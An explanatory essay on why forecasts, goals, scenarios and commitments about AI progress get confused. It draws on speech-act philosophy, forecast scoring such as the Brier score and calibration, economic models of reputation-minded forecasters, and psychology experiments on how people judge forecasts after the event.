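# When forecasts about AI are later treated as broken promises

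## Forecasts, goals, scenarios and promises

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies, forecasters and researchers regularly make statements about when a capability may arrive, how likely a catastrophe is, or what safety work a company expects to finish. People sometimes later judge these statements as if the speaker had guaranteed the outcome. Companies also sometimes commit to doing something and later describe the commitment as only an intention. Suppose a laboratory announces, "We expect X by 2027." An analyst might hear a probability, perhaps 70%, while a supplier hears a plan and starts hiring for it, and a customer hears a pledge and turns down a competitor's offer. If 2027 ends without X, the analyst records a missed forecast, the supplier asks what went wrong with the project, and the customer says the laboratory broke its word.

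The analyst took the sentence as a forecast, which states how likely an outcome is but does not bind the speaker to bring it about. The supplier took it as a goal, an outcome the speaker will try to reach but does not guarantee. The customer took it as a commitment, or promise, in which the speaker takes on an obligation to act that others may rely on. The laboratory could also have offered a scenario, which describes what would follow if stated conditions held, without claiming that they will. People reread a statement when they later treat it as a different kind from the kind its wording expressed.

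| Kind | Example | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | "We put the chance of X by the end of 2027 at 70%." | Over many such forecasts, far more or far fewer than 70% come true |
| Goal | "We are aiming for X by the end of 2027." | The speaker did not try, or never meant to |
| Scenario | "If computing power for training doubles every year, X follows by the end of 2027." | The doubling happens and X does not follow |
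| Commitment | "We will not release X until outside testers have examined it." | The speaker releases X untested |

The same confusion occurs outside AI. OTexts' *Forecasting, planning and goals*, a chapter of a forecasting textbook, warns that businesses often confuse forecasts with goals and plans. In *Demystifying the Black Art of Software Estimation*, McConnell observed that executives who ask for an "estimate" often want a commitment, or a plan for hitting a target they have already chosen. He added that a firm can sensibly commit to less than it expects to deliver, or gamble and commit to more. In an interview with SE Radio, a software engineering podcast, he said the words should be kept apart because people otherwise make commitments while they think they are only estimating.

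### What a promise has that a forecast lacks

Speech acts are things people do by saying something, such as predicting or promising. Searle's *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* sorts them mainly by their purpose, the state of mind they express, and whether the words have to fit the world or the world has to come to fit the words. Predictions belong to a class Searle called representatives and later renamed assertives. Someone who makes a prediction expresses a belief and commits to its truth, with anything from a hunch to total conviction. Promises are commissives, which means that the speaker takes on an obligation and expresses an intention. People can only promise their own actions, but they can predict anything in the future.

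Searle's illustration comes from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man goes round a supermarket with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he takes. At the exit, the two lists are identical. But if both lists say "bacon" and the man bought pork chops, the detective can fix his mistake by changing his list, while the shopper cannot fix his that way.

The same difference applies to revisions. A forecaster who moves her date from 2027 to 2030 on new evidence is correcting her forecast to fit the facts, and if the evidence is good the change should count in her favour. A company that committed to running a test before release, and then deletes the test from its policy because it has not run it, is changing the commitment when it should have kept it, unless the commitment allowed for such changes and said how.

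A sentence's grammar does not show whether it expresses a prediction or an intention. *Intention* (Anscombe, 1957) uses "prediction" broadly to cover both expressions of intention and estimates of the future, and distinguishes them by the justification the speaker would give. *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* (Speaks, 2004) illustrates this with a student who says "I am going to fail this exam." If she explains that she has failed every other exam in the class, she is giving evidence for a prediction, but if she says that she wants to annoy her parents, she is giving a reason for acting and has expressed an intention. Similarly, if a laboratory justifies its statement about X by citing trends in benchmark scores, that suggests a prediction, while an explanation of why the company wants X suggests an intention.

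When a forecast fails, either the forecaster judged badly or the less likely thing happened. But when someone simply does not do what they said they intended, the mistake is one "of performance" rather than of judgement, according to Anscombe's view as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009).

An announced intention is not a promise. Someone who says "I'm going to the cinema tonight" and then stays in wrongs nobody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) lays out several rival accounts of what turns an intention into an obligation, two of which bear directly on forecasts. T. M. Scanlon bases the obligation on assurance. It arises when A deliberately leads B to expect that A will do something, knows that B wants to be sure of it, and acts in order to make B sure, with all of this in the open between them. Judith Jarvis Thomson treats a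 promise as an invitation to rely on someone, which means planning around what they will do and not merely expecting them to do it.

Critics such as Joseph Raz object that accounts of promising based on expectation cannot distinguish it from advising or warning, which also raise expectations. The same problem arises with forecasts, because people plan around them. Someone may leave an umbrella at home because of a weather forecast, but the forecaster has done nothing wrong if it rains. Reliance alone therefore cannot make a statement a commitment. The speaker must have invited others to rely on what the speaker will *do*.

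### When the speaker helps to cause the outcome

Unlike a weather forecaster, an AI laboratory that forecasts its own products influences the outcome, which makes its forecasts harder to distinguish from promises.

Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, compares predicting that you will lose a match with deciding to throw it. Either way, you believe you will lose. You reach the prediction by asking *whether you will* lose, which you could ask about any player, and answering it with evidence. You reach the decision by asking *whether to* lose, which you can ask only about yourself, and answering it with reasons in favour of losing.

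A statement does not come closer to being a promise just because it sounds more confident, since confidence in an outcome and control over it vary separately. In Hieronymi's examples, a person with a genetic condition may face a 30% chance of terminal illness, an uncertain outcome that no decision of hers can change, while a person who is sure she will marry her partner regards the outcome as certain but still dependent in part on her own decision. A laboratory can likewise be more confident about an outcome it has no power over (95%, say) than about one it could settle by a decision that afternoon (50%).

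A speaker can also hold both attitudes at once. Hieronymi argues, against a tradition that goes back to Kant, that prediction and decision do not belong to isolated points of view. You might deliberately lose a match *because* you predict you will lose anyway and want to save your strength. Similarly, a laboratory might forecast that a competitor will reach X by 2027, decide for that reason to get there first, and then say "we expect X by 2027" as both a forecast and a statement of intent.

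According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Velleman held that an intention is a kind of expectation, one that fulfils itself because the person wants it fulfilled. Michael Bratman replied that people expect many things about themselves, such as tripping over a step, without being moved to make them true. People can also intend to do something without expecting to do it, as when a forgetful man intends to post his bills on the way to work but does not believe that he will. Similarly, a laboratory may expect a security breach that it does not intend, or intend to finish a safety evaluation on time without really believing that it will.

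Speaks notes in passing that the student, asked why she will fail, might say, "Because I always do what I want." Her answer is evidence that she will fail only if she wants to. Similarly, when a company supports a forecast by citing its record of hitting milestones, the record is evidence only if the company intends to hit this one too. A listener who hears an intention behind such a forecast is therefore not mistaken.

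### Tests for telling them apart

The wording of a sentence often doesn't show whether it is a forecast or a promise, so the listener has to look at the context. One clue is a stated probability or condition. Hardly anyone promises something "with 70% probability", so a speaker who gives such a number is deliberately making a forecast. A date given without either is harder to interpret. O'Reilly's *Software Estimation Tips* advises remembering that a single figure never has a probability of 100%, and asking what its probability is.

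In *evidence agency and bad faith*, an interview in 3:16 AM, the philosopher Berislav Marušić says that people can commit to something difficult, but not to something that isn't up to them. On this view, a company can commit to publishing its test results, but it can't commit to a new training method working, because that depends on facts no company controls.

Two more questions are whether the speaker invited people to plan around its conduct, knowing that they wanted assurance, and whether it gained when they did, for example by winning a customer or persuading a regulator to hold off. Gain alone proves little, because forecasters also earn money from honest forecasts, but it does show that the speaker had a motive not to correct people who took its statement as a commitment.

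These tests can conflict, and when they do, control and invited reliance should weigh most. Suppose a company says, "There is a 70% chance that we will publish our evaluation before release." The company gives a probability, but publication depends only on its own choice. In *What's wrong with promising to try?*, Marušić (2017) argued that people who promise only to *try* to do something that is entirely up to them hide a choice by pretending that circumstances might prevent it. Giving a probability for one's own free decision can hide a choice in the same way.

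### Four routes to a rereading

The simplest way for a forecast to end up being treated as a promise is for someone to leave out the probability. For example, a laboratory says there is a 70% chance of X by the end of 2027, a headline writer shortens this to "X by 2027, says laboratory", and a year later critics quote the headline. Sometimes the forecasters themselves leave out the probability, in a slide or an interview.

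A scenario can also lose its condition when people repeat it. "If computing power keeps doubling, X follows by the end of 2027" is a scenario. Without its first clause, it becomes an unconditional forecast, and people will count it as wrong if X doesn't happen, even if the doubling stopped before then and the scenario was never tested.

A forecast can also be mistaken for a promise when readers treat its most likely date as a deadline. Suppose a forecaster gives X a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 16% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 9% in 2030, with the remaining 43% spread thinly over later years and "never". Her most likely year, the mode, is 2027. Her median, the date by which she gives X a 50% chance of having arrived, falls in 2030, because her probabilities add up to 48% by the end of 2029 and 57% by the end of 2030. She can truthfully call 2027 the most likely year while giving an 80% chance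 that X will not arrive that year. Forecasts tend to have this lopsided shape when a technology might come soon but might also take decades. A year in a title, as in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, is easy to mistake for a due date.

In *Software effort estimation terminology*, Grimstad, Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold (2005) describe how estimates in their own research were treated as budgets. Two of them had surveyed Norwegian software companies in 2003 and compared the work that projects took with the "most likely effort" the contractors had estimated at the planning stage. Government projects exceeded these estimates by more than private ones did. The front page of Norway's largest morning newspaper then announced yearly overruns of 6 billion kroner in government IT projects, and some members of parliament took this as proof of wasted public money. But the survey had not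 looked at budgets. A budget normally adds a buffer for risk to the most likely effort, so a project can exceed its estimate and still stay within budget. The researchers partly blamed themselves for not making this difference clear.

Grimstad and colleagues also gave figures showing how much the type of estimate matters. In one Norwegian company, projects with "most likely" estimates took on average 11% more effort than estimated, while projects whose estimates included a buffer took 8% less. With the buffers removed, the second group had also overrun its estimates, by about 10%. The two groups were about equally good at estimating, and one looked careless only because its estimates had no buffer.

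The last route starts with informal assurances that are firmer than the written text. A company may publish a careful document, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards that different AI capabilities call for, while its staff describe the document in talks, interviews and private conversations. If the staff make it sound firmer than it is, listeners will hold the company to what they heard, and the company will point to what it wrote.

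The reverse happens when a commitment is later reinterpreted as a goal, usually by the speaker. Unlike the other reinterpretations, which remove qualifications, this one adds them, such as a probability nobody mentioned at the time or a condition ("provided our competitors did the same") that appears only after the company has failed to act.

It is sometimes fair to treat a forecast as a promise, because Scanlon's principle does not require the word "promise". An executive might tell worried officials that the company "expects" to hold a model back until testers have examined it. If the executive knows that the officials want assurance and means to give it, and the decision is the company's alone, the executive has in effect made a promise, and the officials are right to say so afterwards. There are also weaker duties. Pomona College's *Hume, Kant, & Nietzsche* (2023), a set of course notes,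 points out that under Scanlon's other principles, a person who has raised an expectation sometimes need only warn that it is mistaken. By that standard, a laboratory that learns in March that X will not come this year, and knows that customers are planning around it, owes them a correction even though it never promised X. Treating a forecast as a promise is unfair when the speaker gave odds and did not control the result, and the listener remembered only the date.

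### How to judge a forecast as a forecast

The usual standard for holding forecasters to account without treating their forecasts as promises is calibration, which is how closely their stated probabilities match how often such events happen. A calibrated forecaster's 20% forecasts come true about one time in five. If none of them ever came true, her probabilities would be too high.

Calibration is not enough, because a lazy forecaster can have it. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated and no help to anyone. The Brier score also rewards forecasts that tell one day from another. For a single forecast it is the squared gap between the stated probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

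Brier score = (p − o)²

Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25 every time. Suppose one forecaster gives X a 70% probability of arriving by the end of 2027 and another gives it 95%. If X arrives by then, they score (0.70 − 1)² = 0.09 and (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025, so the second forecaster does slightly better. If it does not, they score 0.49 and about 0.90, and the second forecaster does much worse.

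Because of this lopsidedness, a forecaster's expected score is lowest, and therefore best, when she reports what she believes. If her real belief is q and she reports p, her expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term reflects how uncertain the matter is, and she cannot change it. The first is smallest, at zero, when p = q. If she believes 70% and says so, she expects a score of 0.21. If she says 95% to sound impressive, she expects about 0.27.

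The likelihood ratio measures how much one miss should count against her. It is the probability of what happened if one view of the forecaster is right, divided by its probability if the rival view is right. Suppose the charitable view is that she is calibrated, so her 70% forecasts fail 30% of the time, and the uncharitable view is that she is guessing, so they fail half the time. After one miss, the ratio is 0.5 / 0.3, or about 1.7 in favour of guessing. An observer who began evenly split between the two views should now think it about 62% likely that she is guessing, which is far from certain. Even the most hostile hypothesis, that the things she calls 70% likely *never* happen, is favoured over calibration by a ratio of only 1 / 0.3, or about 3.3.

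A missed forecast is stronger evidence against the forecaster when the stated confidence was higher. A miss at 95% gives a ratio of 0.5 / 0.05 = 10 in favour of guessing, and moves the same observer from 50% to 91%. A long record is also stronger evidence than a single case. If seven out of ten forecasts at 70% fail, the ratio is about 13, provided the ten were independent. AI forecasts often are not, since one chip shortage could make several fail at once, and ten related results are weaker evidence than ten independent ones.

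A customer who heard a pledge does not need this arithmetic. If the laboratory promised something within its power and did not do it, that one case is enough to show that it broke its word. Someone who rereads a 70% forecast as a promise therefore treats a single miss as proof, when the arithmetic gives a ratio of only 1.7.

All these measures need a probability and resolution criteria, which are rules fixed in advance for deciding whether the event happened. "AI could do X by 2027" gives no probability. It is compatible with X happening or not happening by then, so no run of such outcomes could show that the speaker was badly calibrated. Vague words can also mislead the person who acts on them. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that a plan to topple Fidel Castro had a "fair chance". The officer who wrote the phrase reportedly meant about a one-in-four chance, but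 Kennedy took it as more encouraging than that.

Experiments by the psychologist Karl Halvor Teigen suggest that listeners do not treat words such as "possible" as rough numbers. In *EADM Lifetime Contribution Award, SPUDM 2025*, a lecture on his career, Teigen (2025) describes two imaginary forecasters of the oil price. One says it is "possible" that the price will reach $20, the other that it is "not quite certain". Two thirds of the people he asked thought the second forecaster meant a higher probability. He told another group that the price did reach $20 and asked who had been more right, and two thirds chose the first forecaster. The Brier score would have favoured the second, for giving the higher probability to something that happened. People seem to have chosen the first because "possible" draws attention to the event happening, while "not quite certain" draws attention to its not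 happening.

"Likely" was just as ambiguous. When participants saw a range of possible costs for a highway, 79% called the narrow central band "likely", although it had only a 16% chance. Few said so of bands at the edges with the same probability. A "likely" date may therefore be only the most probable of many possible dates. People tend to use "can" for extremes. Asked how long a computer battery *can* last, they tended to name durations that hardly any battery in the sample had reached. Teigen does not conclude that numbers should replace words, since words also convey advice and emphasis that a percentage leaves out. But a researcher who says that a system "could" arrive by 2027 may well be naming the earliest date she thinks possible, and a listener can't tell from the word how improbable she thinks that date is.

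## Models of forecasters who care about their reputation

The Brier score rewards a forecaster for saying what she believes, but few people use it to judge forecasts. They remember who gave a false alarm and who failed to warn of a disaster. A forecaster who expects this may adjust her forecast away from what she believes or keep it to herself.

A small model illustrates the problem. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has probability p, and can either warn of it or stay silent. Speaking brings her a benefit B, such as attention or the sense of having done her duty. If she warns and nothing happens, she loses L. If she stays silent and the event happens, she loses M. On average a warning is worth B − (1 − p)L to her and silence is worth −pM, so she warns only if

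p > (L − B) / (L + M)

Let L = 1 and B = 0.2. If people blame a missed disaster as much as a false alarm (M = 1), the forecaster warns only if she puts the probability of disaster above 0.4. If they blame it nine times as much (M = 9), she warns above 0.08. A forecaster who sees a 20% risk therefore stays silent in the first case and warns in the second, even though the penalty for a false alarm is the same in both.

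Neither threshold depends on how high a risk must be for the public to want a warning. If precautions cost 10 and would prevent damage of 100, people should want to hear about any risk above 10%. With M = 1, the forecaster hides every risk between 10% and 40%. With M = 9, she also warns of some risks too small to justify the precautions. Rereading a forecast as a promise makes matters worse, because people punish a broken promise more harshly than a miss. If L increases to 3 while M stays at 1, the threshold rises from 40% to 70%.

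The Brier score creates no such threshold, but it protects honesty only when people have to answer. Suppose she still gets 0.2 for speaking, but her Brier score is subtracted from it. An honest forecast loses her p(1 − p) on average, which is more than 0.2 whenever p is between about 28% and 72%, so she skips the most uncertain questions. Scoring silence as a forecast of 50%, a penalty of 0.25, would remove the incentive to skip them.

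### Why speaking can cost reputation before the outcome is known

The small model's penalties are assumed, whereas Smirnov and Starkov (2026), in *Timing of Predictions in Dynamic Cheap Talk*, derive them from the reasoning of a rational audience. Each analyst is either an expert or a "quack", and only the analyst knows which. One of two possible outcomes will become public on a fixed date. Experts may learn the outcome at a random time before then, while quacks learn nothing. Each analyst can make at most one prediction, at any time. All of them want the audience to think they are experts, both before and after it learns the outcome. Smirnov and Starkov look for equilibria in which experts report the outcome as soon as they learn it and otherwise stay silent.

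Quacks have to imitate everything experts do, because if only experts predicted in January, a January prediction would prove expertise and every quack would make one. So in equilibrium, quacks must find an early prediction, a late one and silence equally attractive. Experts who know the answer in January must also have no reason to wait until February. Experts are certain to be right and quacks are guessing, so the reward for a correct prediction matters more to experts. The audience therefore has to reward a correct early prediction more than a correct late one.

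That reward would lead all the quacks to predict early unless waiting gave them a better reputation in the meantime. An analyst who has just made a prediction must therefore look less expert than one who has not. The audience's beliefs must average out to what they were before, so if predicting lowers an analyst's reputation, staying silent must raise it. Later predictions lower reputation more, because analysts who have stayed silent have more reputation to lose and because quacks make a larger share of late predictions.

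To see how large these effects are in their two-period example, suppose half of all analysts are experts, an expert who does not yet know the answer has a 50% chance of learning it in each period, and the rewards of reputation rise with the square of the odds that an analyst is an expert.

| What the analyst has done | Audience's probability that the analyst is an expert |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet, at the start | 50% |
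| Predicted in period 1, outcome unknown | 49% |
| Stayed silent in period 1 | 51% |
| Predicted in period 2, outcome unknown | 47% |
| Stayed silent throughout | 56% |
| Predicted correctly in period 1 | 66% |
| Predicted correctly in period 2 | 64% |
| Predicted wrongly | 0% |

The early dip is small here, and it happens because the audience knows that some of the people talking are guessing, not because it is angry over a broken promise. The last row, where one wrong prediction completely destroys a reputation, is closer to how people treat a broken promise. In the basic model, the audience is right to conclude from one miss that the analyst is a quack, because experts speak only when they know the answer. Smirnov and Starkov show that their main results can still hold when experts' information is imperfect, but a miss then no longer proves that the analyst is a quack. An audience that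 dismisses an AI forecaster after one miss is assuming that real experts know for certain when a capability will arrive, which nobody can.

The result also depends on analysts being able to choose when to speak, and on very large rewards for those at the top. Smirnov and Starkov call markets with such rewards superstar markets, and give star financial analysts as an example. Without these rewards, quacks would not take the gamble, and analysts would make all their predictions on a single date. In that case a prediction can *raise* a reputation. A survey that asks every AI researcher, in the same month, to predict a date is closer to this case than a public debate in which people speak when they like.

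Laboratory evidence supports the idea that people keep quiet to protect their credibility. In *Fool Me Once* (Cooper, Hamman and Weber, 2020), an adviser told five investors, over 20 rounds, whether to put money into a project. The adviser knew more than they did about the project's quality and often gained from investment that hurt them. Advisers still held back from recommending investment, often even when the project could have paid off if most of the group had invested. Investors were more likely to follow recommendations to invest when advisers made fewer of them, and less likely after one had failed, even if it failed only because too few investors had followed it. When advisers moved to new groups who could see their record, bad advice to the old group still counted against them.

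Forecasters may also stay silent to avoid direct costs, such as lawsuits. Gropp, Karapandza and Opferkuch (2016), in *The Forward-looking Disclosures of Corporate Managers*, model managers who can make optimistic statements to raise money for a project. When such statements are costly, managers make only those that tell investors something. But if the costs are significant, managers of transparent firms stop making them, since investors already know most of what the managers could tell them. Managers of opaque or profitable firms may stay accurate to keep investors' trust. Gropp and colleagues also found that forward-looking statements in American companies' annual reports declined between 2001 and 2009. They suggest that a 2002 law on corporate transparency may be the reason, though the trend alone can't show that.

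### When forecasters herd and when they exaggerate

Forecasters who do speak may still give a forecast that differs from what they believe. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) starts with a forecaster who combines a view everyone shares with private evidence. Suppose the shared view puts the arrival of X in 2040, and her own equally reliable evidence points to 2030. Her honest forecast is the average, 2035.

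Now suppose she wants people to think she is well informed, and they take her forecast at face value. If she forecasts 2035, they can infer that her evidence pointed to 2030. But she expects X around 2035, so she expects that evidence to look about five years off. If she says the middle of 2037 instead, they infer that her evidence pointed to 2035, which is her best guess and therefore what she most wants them to think her evidence showed. In general, she herds towards the shared view by giving her evidence a weight of w² where an honest forecaster would give it w, which here means a quarter instead of a half.

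A clever audience will correct for this, which gives her a reason to shade further. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that no equilibrium exists in which the audience learns everything she knows. In one equilibrium that does exist, forecasters say only "earlier than people think" or "later than people think". If the shared view has a standard deviation of ten years, the audience should read "earlier" as about 2034, whether a forecaster's evidence pointed to 2030 or to 2039. The forecasts are then unbiased but crude. A forecaster who says that X may come "sooner than many expect" could be responding to this pressure, or she could simply not know more than that.

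Contests have the opposite effect. If only the closest of many forecasters wins, someone who stays near the shared view shares the prize with many others when she is right. Moving further from that view makes her a little less likely to win but leaves fewer people to share the prize with if she does. With the numbers above, the equilibrium weight on her own evidence rises from 0.5 to about 0.62, and she forecasts late 2033. Forecasters also exaggerate if they know how good they are. Better forecasters have evidence that deserves more weight, so their forecasts are further from the shared view on average, and exaggerating therefore makes a forecaster look more talented.

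Most of the evidence Ottaviani and Sørensen review, much of it on analysts' forecasts of company earnings, points to exaggeration. Some economists had doubted the earlier findings because forecasters' errors tend to be correlated, which leaves fewer independent cases than there seem to be. Later studies allowed for this and still found exaggeration. But exaggeration is consistent with both the contest model and the model in which forecasters know their own ability, so the evidence does not settle why forecasters exaggerate.

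In this model, forecasters are honest again if the audience commits in advance to judging them only by the size of their errors. Resolution criteria and a fixed score are meant to establish that commitment. The audience must stick to it even when a forecaster's boldness or caution seems to reveal something more about her.

In their 2006 model, Ottaviani and Sørensen assume that the forecaster does not care what people do with her forecast. Many people who talk about AI do care, since a company may want investment and a campaigner may want regulation. Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2011), in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, combine the bias from such motives with reputation and contests in one model. The 2006 model also uses bell curves, which fit AI timelines poorly because those often have a long tail of late dates. Its audience learns the outcome straight after the forecast,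 whereas a person who forecasts X for 2040 may have changed careers before anyone can check.

### Judging only the disasters

After the financial crisis of 2007–08, newspapers celebrated the economists who had predicted it. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows why this is a bad way to judge forecasters. The paper compares three forecasters on 10,000 simulated outcomes, which are scattered around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The perfect forecaster makes the best use of partial information about each outcome. The uninformed forecaster always predicts zero. The "extremist" has the same information as the perfect forecaster but adds 2.5 to every forecast, which makes the forecasts far too high. The table gives each forecaster's average squared error, where lower is better.

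| Forecaster | All outcomes | Highest 5% of outcomes only |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Uninformed | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist, who always predicts calamity, is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the extreme cases, and so will look wise to an audience that checks forecasts only after calamities. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma. The dilemma is worst when events are hard to predict, because even excellent forecasts of such events stay close to the average and miss most extremes.

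The same thing happened with real data. Lerch and colleagues compared four statistical models that forecast American economic growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. The model that forecast growth best over the whole period did worse than a simple baseline in the quarters with the weakest growth, about a tenth of the total. For inflation, counting only the high-inflation quarters made all four models look better at forecasting a year ahead than at forecasting the current quarter, which makes no sense as a measure of skill. Lerch and colleagues also cite work by Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang on economists in a *Wall Street Journal* survey, where those who did well on extreme outcomes tended to do worse overall.

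The remedy is to count every case. Critics can fairly collect all the occasions on which a forecaster said "at least 20%" and see how often the event followed, because that selects cases by what she said. Judging forecasters only on disasters selects cases by what happened. It rewards alarm and, in the small model, raises M. Judging them only on quiet years makes the same mistake, but rewards complacency and raises L. Some scores give extreme events extra weight without encouraging exaggeration, but in simulations by Lerch and colleagues they were usually no better than ordinary scores at identifying the better forecaster.

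### Punishing the pattern instead of the miss

Penalties also have a different effect when every case is counted. In *Costly miscalibration* (2021), Guo and Shmaya study a website that gives customers probabilities to persuade them to buy. Customers see the forecasts but not the method behind them. The website is penalized when its stated probabilities differ from how often the events happen, and the penalty grows with the gap.

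In one example, a quarter of all products are good. A customer gains 1 from a good product and loses 1 on a bad one, so she is willing to buy only if the chance of a good one is at least 50%. If there is no penalty for miscalibration, the website will say whatever sells best about every product, and customers will ignore it. If there is a penalty, the website can say "50%" about all the good products and a third of the bad ones, and "0%" about the rest, which is perfectly calibrated. It has an incentive to say "50%" more often, but each extra bad product it includes widens the gap between the forecast and the actual share of good products, which raises the penalty.

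When the penalty for miscalibration is low, customers guard against this temptation by buying only some of the time. As the penalty rises, they can trust the forecasts more, and once it is high enough they buy whenever they hear "50%". The website itself benefits, because it can now persuade people. A high penalty has almost the same effect as the website publicly committing to its method in advance.

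Half the products labelled "50%" still turn out bad. A penalty for every failed recommendation would punish this honest website repeatedly and might lead it to say nothing. A penalty for miscalibration would not affect it, because the products fail as often as its labels predict.

Guo and Shmaya tried such a check on Redfin, a property website that called a home "hot" to mean it had at least a 70% chance of an accepted offer within two weeks. They followed 2,150 hot homes in and around Chicago in 2018, and 53.1% had an accepted offer in that time. With that many homes, the shortfall was very unlikely to be due to chance.

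AI forecasters rarely have close to 2,150 comparable cases. A calibrated forecaster who makes ten independent forecasts at 70% will see five or fewer come true about 15% of the time, so a record no better than Redfin's would be weak evidence against her. A calibrated forecaster can also withhold information. The website in the example never tells customers which of its "50%" products are good, even if it knows. When the penalty for miscalibration is low, the website may choose more extreme claims than it otherwise would, because cheating on them is easier to detect. The result that its best strategy is calibrated depends on how one measures the gap, and fails for at least one common measure.

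### Forecasting one's own actions

None of these models covers a speaker who forecasts her own actions. Central banks do this when they say where interest rates are heading, a practice called forward guidance. In 2012 the economist Jeffrey Campbell and colleagues divided it into two kinds. Delphic guidance, named after the oracle, is a forecast of the bank's likely policy based on what the bank knows. Odyssean guidance is a commitment, named after Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast before he heard the Sirens. Listeners can mistake one for the other, as many Australian borrowers did with the Reserve Bank of Australia's pandemic-era statements on interest rates.

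Bassetto (2019), in *Forward Guidance*, argues that announcing a commitment adds nothing if the public already knows everything the central bank knows. In his model, the bank is tempted to surprise people with extra inflation, but resists because they would stop trusting it and expect high inflation from then on. That threat works equally well whether the bank announced 2% inflation or people simply expected it. Guidance becomes useful when the bank knows something the public does not. If it knows more about the economy, it should usually publish that information directly. But if it knows more about its own aims or beliefs, people need that information only to predict what it will do, so a statement about future policy is the natural thing to give them.

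This suggests that an AI company with test results that outsiders lack would generally help them more by sharing the results than by hinting at its release plans. If outsiders don't know how much risk the company would accept, they can learn something from a statement of what it will do that they couldn't learn from test results. Bassetto assumes that the public can work out the right policy without being told and can see afterwards whether the bank followed it. Outsiders often can't do either with an AI company's safety work, so a written commitment can still be useful because it gives them something definite to check.

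A speaker's patience limits how precise its guidance can be. In one of Bassetto's numerical examples, a bank that cares enough about the future can credibly announce its exact inflation plan. A less patient bank can credibly give only a range, and a still less patient one can say nothing useful. Bassetto adds that guidance may be harder to make credible in rare situations, such as when interest rates are near zero, although a reputation earned in ordinary times may carry over. A promise to stop training a dangerous model has the same problem, because the company may never have had to keep one like it. Outsiders can look at the company's record on more routine commitments, but those are much easier to keep.

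### Warnings that change the outcome

Most speakers in these models, apart from Bassetto's central bank, are trying to predict something they cannot change. But an AI company can speed up or delay the capability it forecasts, and a warning can prevent the catastrophe it describes. Ottaviani and Sørensen do extend their model to forecasts that move stock prices, and they find similar distortions. Lerch and colleagues note that two marketing researchers had already used the name "forecaster's dilemma" in 1995 for forecasts that influence which products firms develop.

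Adding this to the small model makes silence more attractive. Suppose a warning prevents a fraction e of the disasters that would otherwise have happened, and people can't tell a disaster that someone prevented from one that was never coming. They then blame the forecaster for a false alarm in both cases, and she warns only if

p > (L − B) / (L(1 − e) + M)

With L = 1, B = 0.2 and M = 1, the threshold is 0.4 if warnings do nothing, 0.53 if they prevent half of all disasters and 0.8 if they prevent every one. She is therefore less willing to give warnings when they prevent more disasters. She would do better if her audience considered whether people acted on the warning and whether the danger was real when she gave it.

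In the even harder case of human extinction, nobody would be left to blame a forecaster who had stayed silent, so M falls to zero and the threshold is 0.8 even if warnings have no effect. The forecaster's dilemma is also reversed, because people can only check forecasts of extinction when it has not happened, and then whoever gave the lowest probability always looks best.

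## Experiments on how people judge forecasts and warnings after the event

In the models above, the audience penalises misses and false alarms in some regular way. Psychologists and economists have tested real audiences, usually by showing people a forecast, telling them what happened, and then asking how right the forecaster was or watching whether they follow her next time. Hardly anyone in these experiments judges forecasts in line with the Brier score. People's judgements depend heavily on where the forecaster put the ends of her range and whether she worded her odds as the chance of the event happening or of it not happening.

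### Inside the range or outside it

Teigen, Løhre and Hohle (2018), in *The boundary effect*, told 248 Americans about two geologists who had predicted how far a flood would spread from a river. Geologist A gave a 50% probability that the water would reach 4 to 7 km, and Geologist B gave a 90% probability that it would reach 2 to 9 km. These forecasts are compatible, since A could have arrived at B's range by widening the limits until they covered 90% of the possibilities. Participants then learned that the flood had reached 2, 3, 8 or 9 km, distances that were all outside A's range but inside B's or on its edge. On a scale from 1 (completely wrong) to 7 (completely correct), they rated A 3.17 and B 6.06 on average.

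If both geologists are calibrated, 40% of floods will fall outside A's narrow range but within B's wide one. A had allowed for this by giving the narrow range only a 50% chance. Participants had noticed the percentages, since 87% of them said that B was more certain, but A's lower percentage did not keep them from favoring B when they judged who was right.

The ends of the range affected students' judgments even more than the accuracy of the best guess did. In another of the experiments, some Norwegian students read a forecast that a flood would reach 2 to 8 km, most likely 5 km, and others read a forecast of 5 to 7 km, most likely 6 km. The flood reached 8 km. Students rated the wide forecast more correct, although the narrow one had the closer best guess. Telling them that the wide range was 90% likely and the narrow one 70% likely made no difference. The gap in ratings was even larger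 among students who were good with numbers.

A forecaster could therefore protect herself by giving a wide range, but she may seem less certain and less expert before the outcome is known. When the geologists predicted the length of a lava flow without giving percentages, one with a range of 25 to 35 km and the other with 5 to 55 km, 88% of participants thought the narrow forecaster was more certain and 87% thought that forecaster had more advanced models. The lava then flowed 45, 55 or 65 km, and participants marked the narrow forecaster down in every case. They rated the wide forecaster about as correct at 55 km, the end of the range, as at 45 km, and marked that forecaster down only at 65 km. In AI, where years can pass between a forecast and its outcome, a speaker who gives a narrow range of dates could seem expert for a long time before anyone checks.

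People judge a single-number forecast differently from a range. Teigen and colleagues had one hydrologist say that a lake would "most likely" rise by 40 cm and another that it would most likely rise by 20 to 60 cm. Ratings of the single-number forecast fell with every extra 10 cm of water. Ratings of the range stayed level from 40 to 60 cm and dropped at 70 cm. Students' trust in the second hydrologist's future forecasts followed the same pattern. If the same holds for dates, people will judge a forecaster who names only her most likely year by how far off that year was, however much probability she privately gave to later years.

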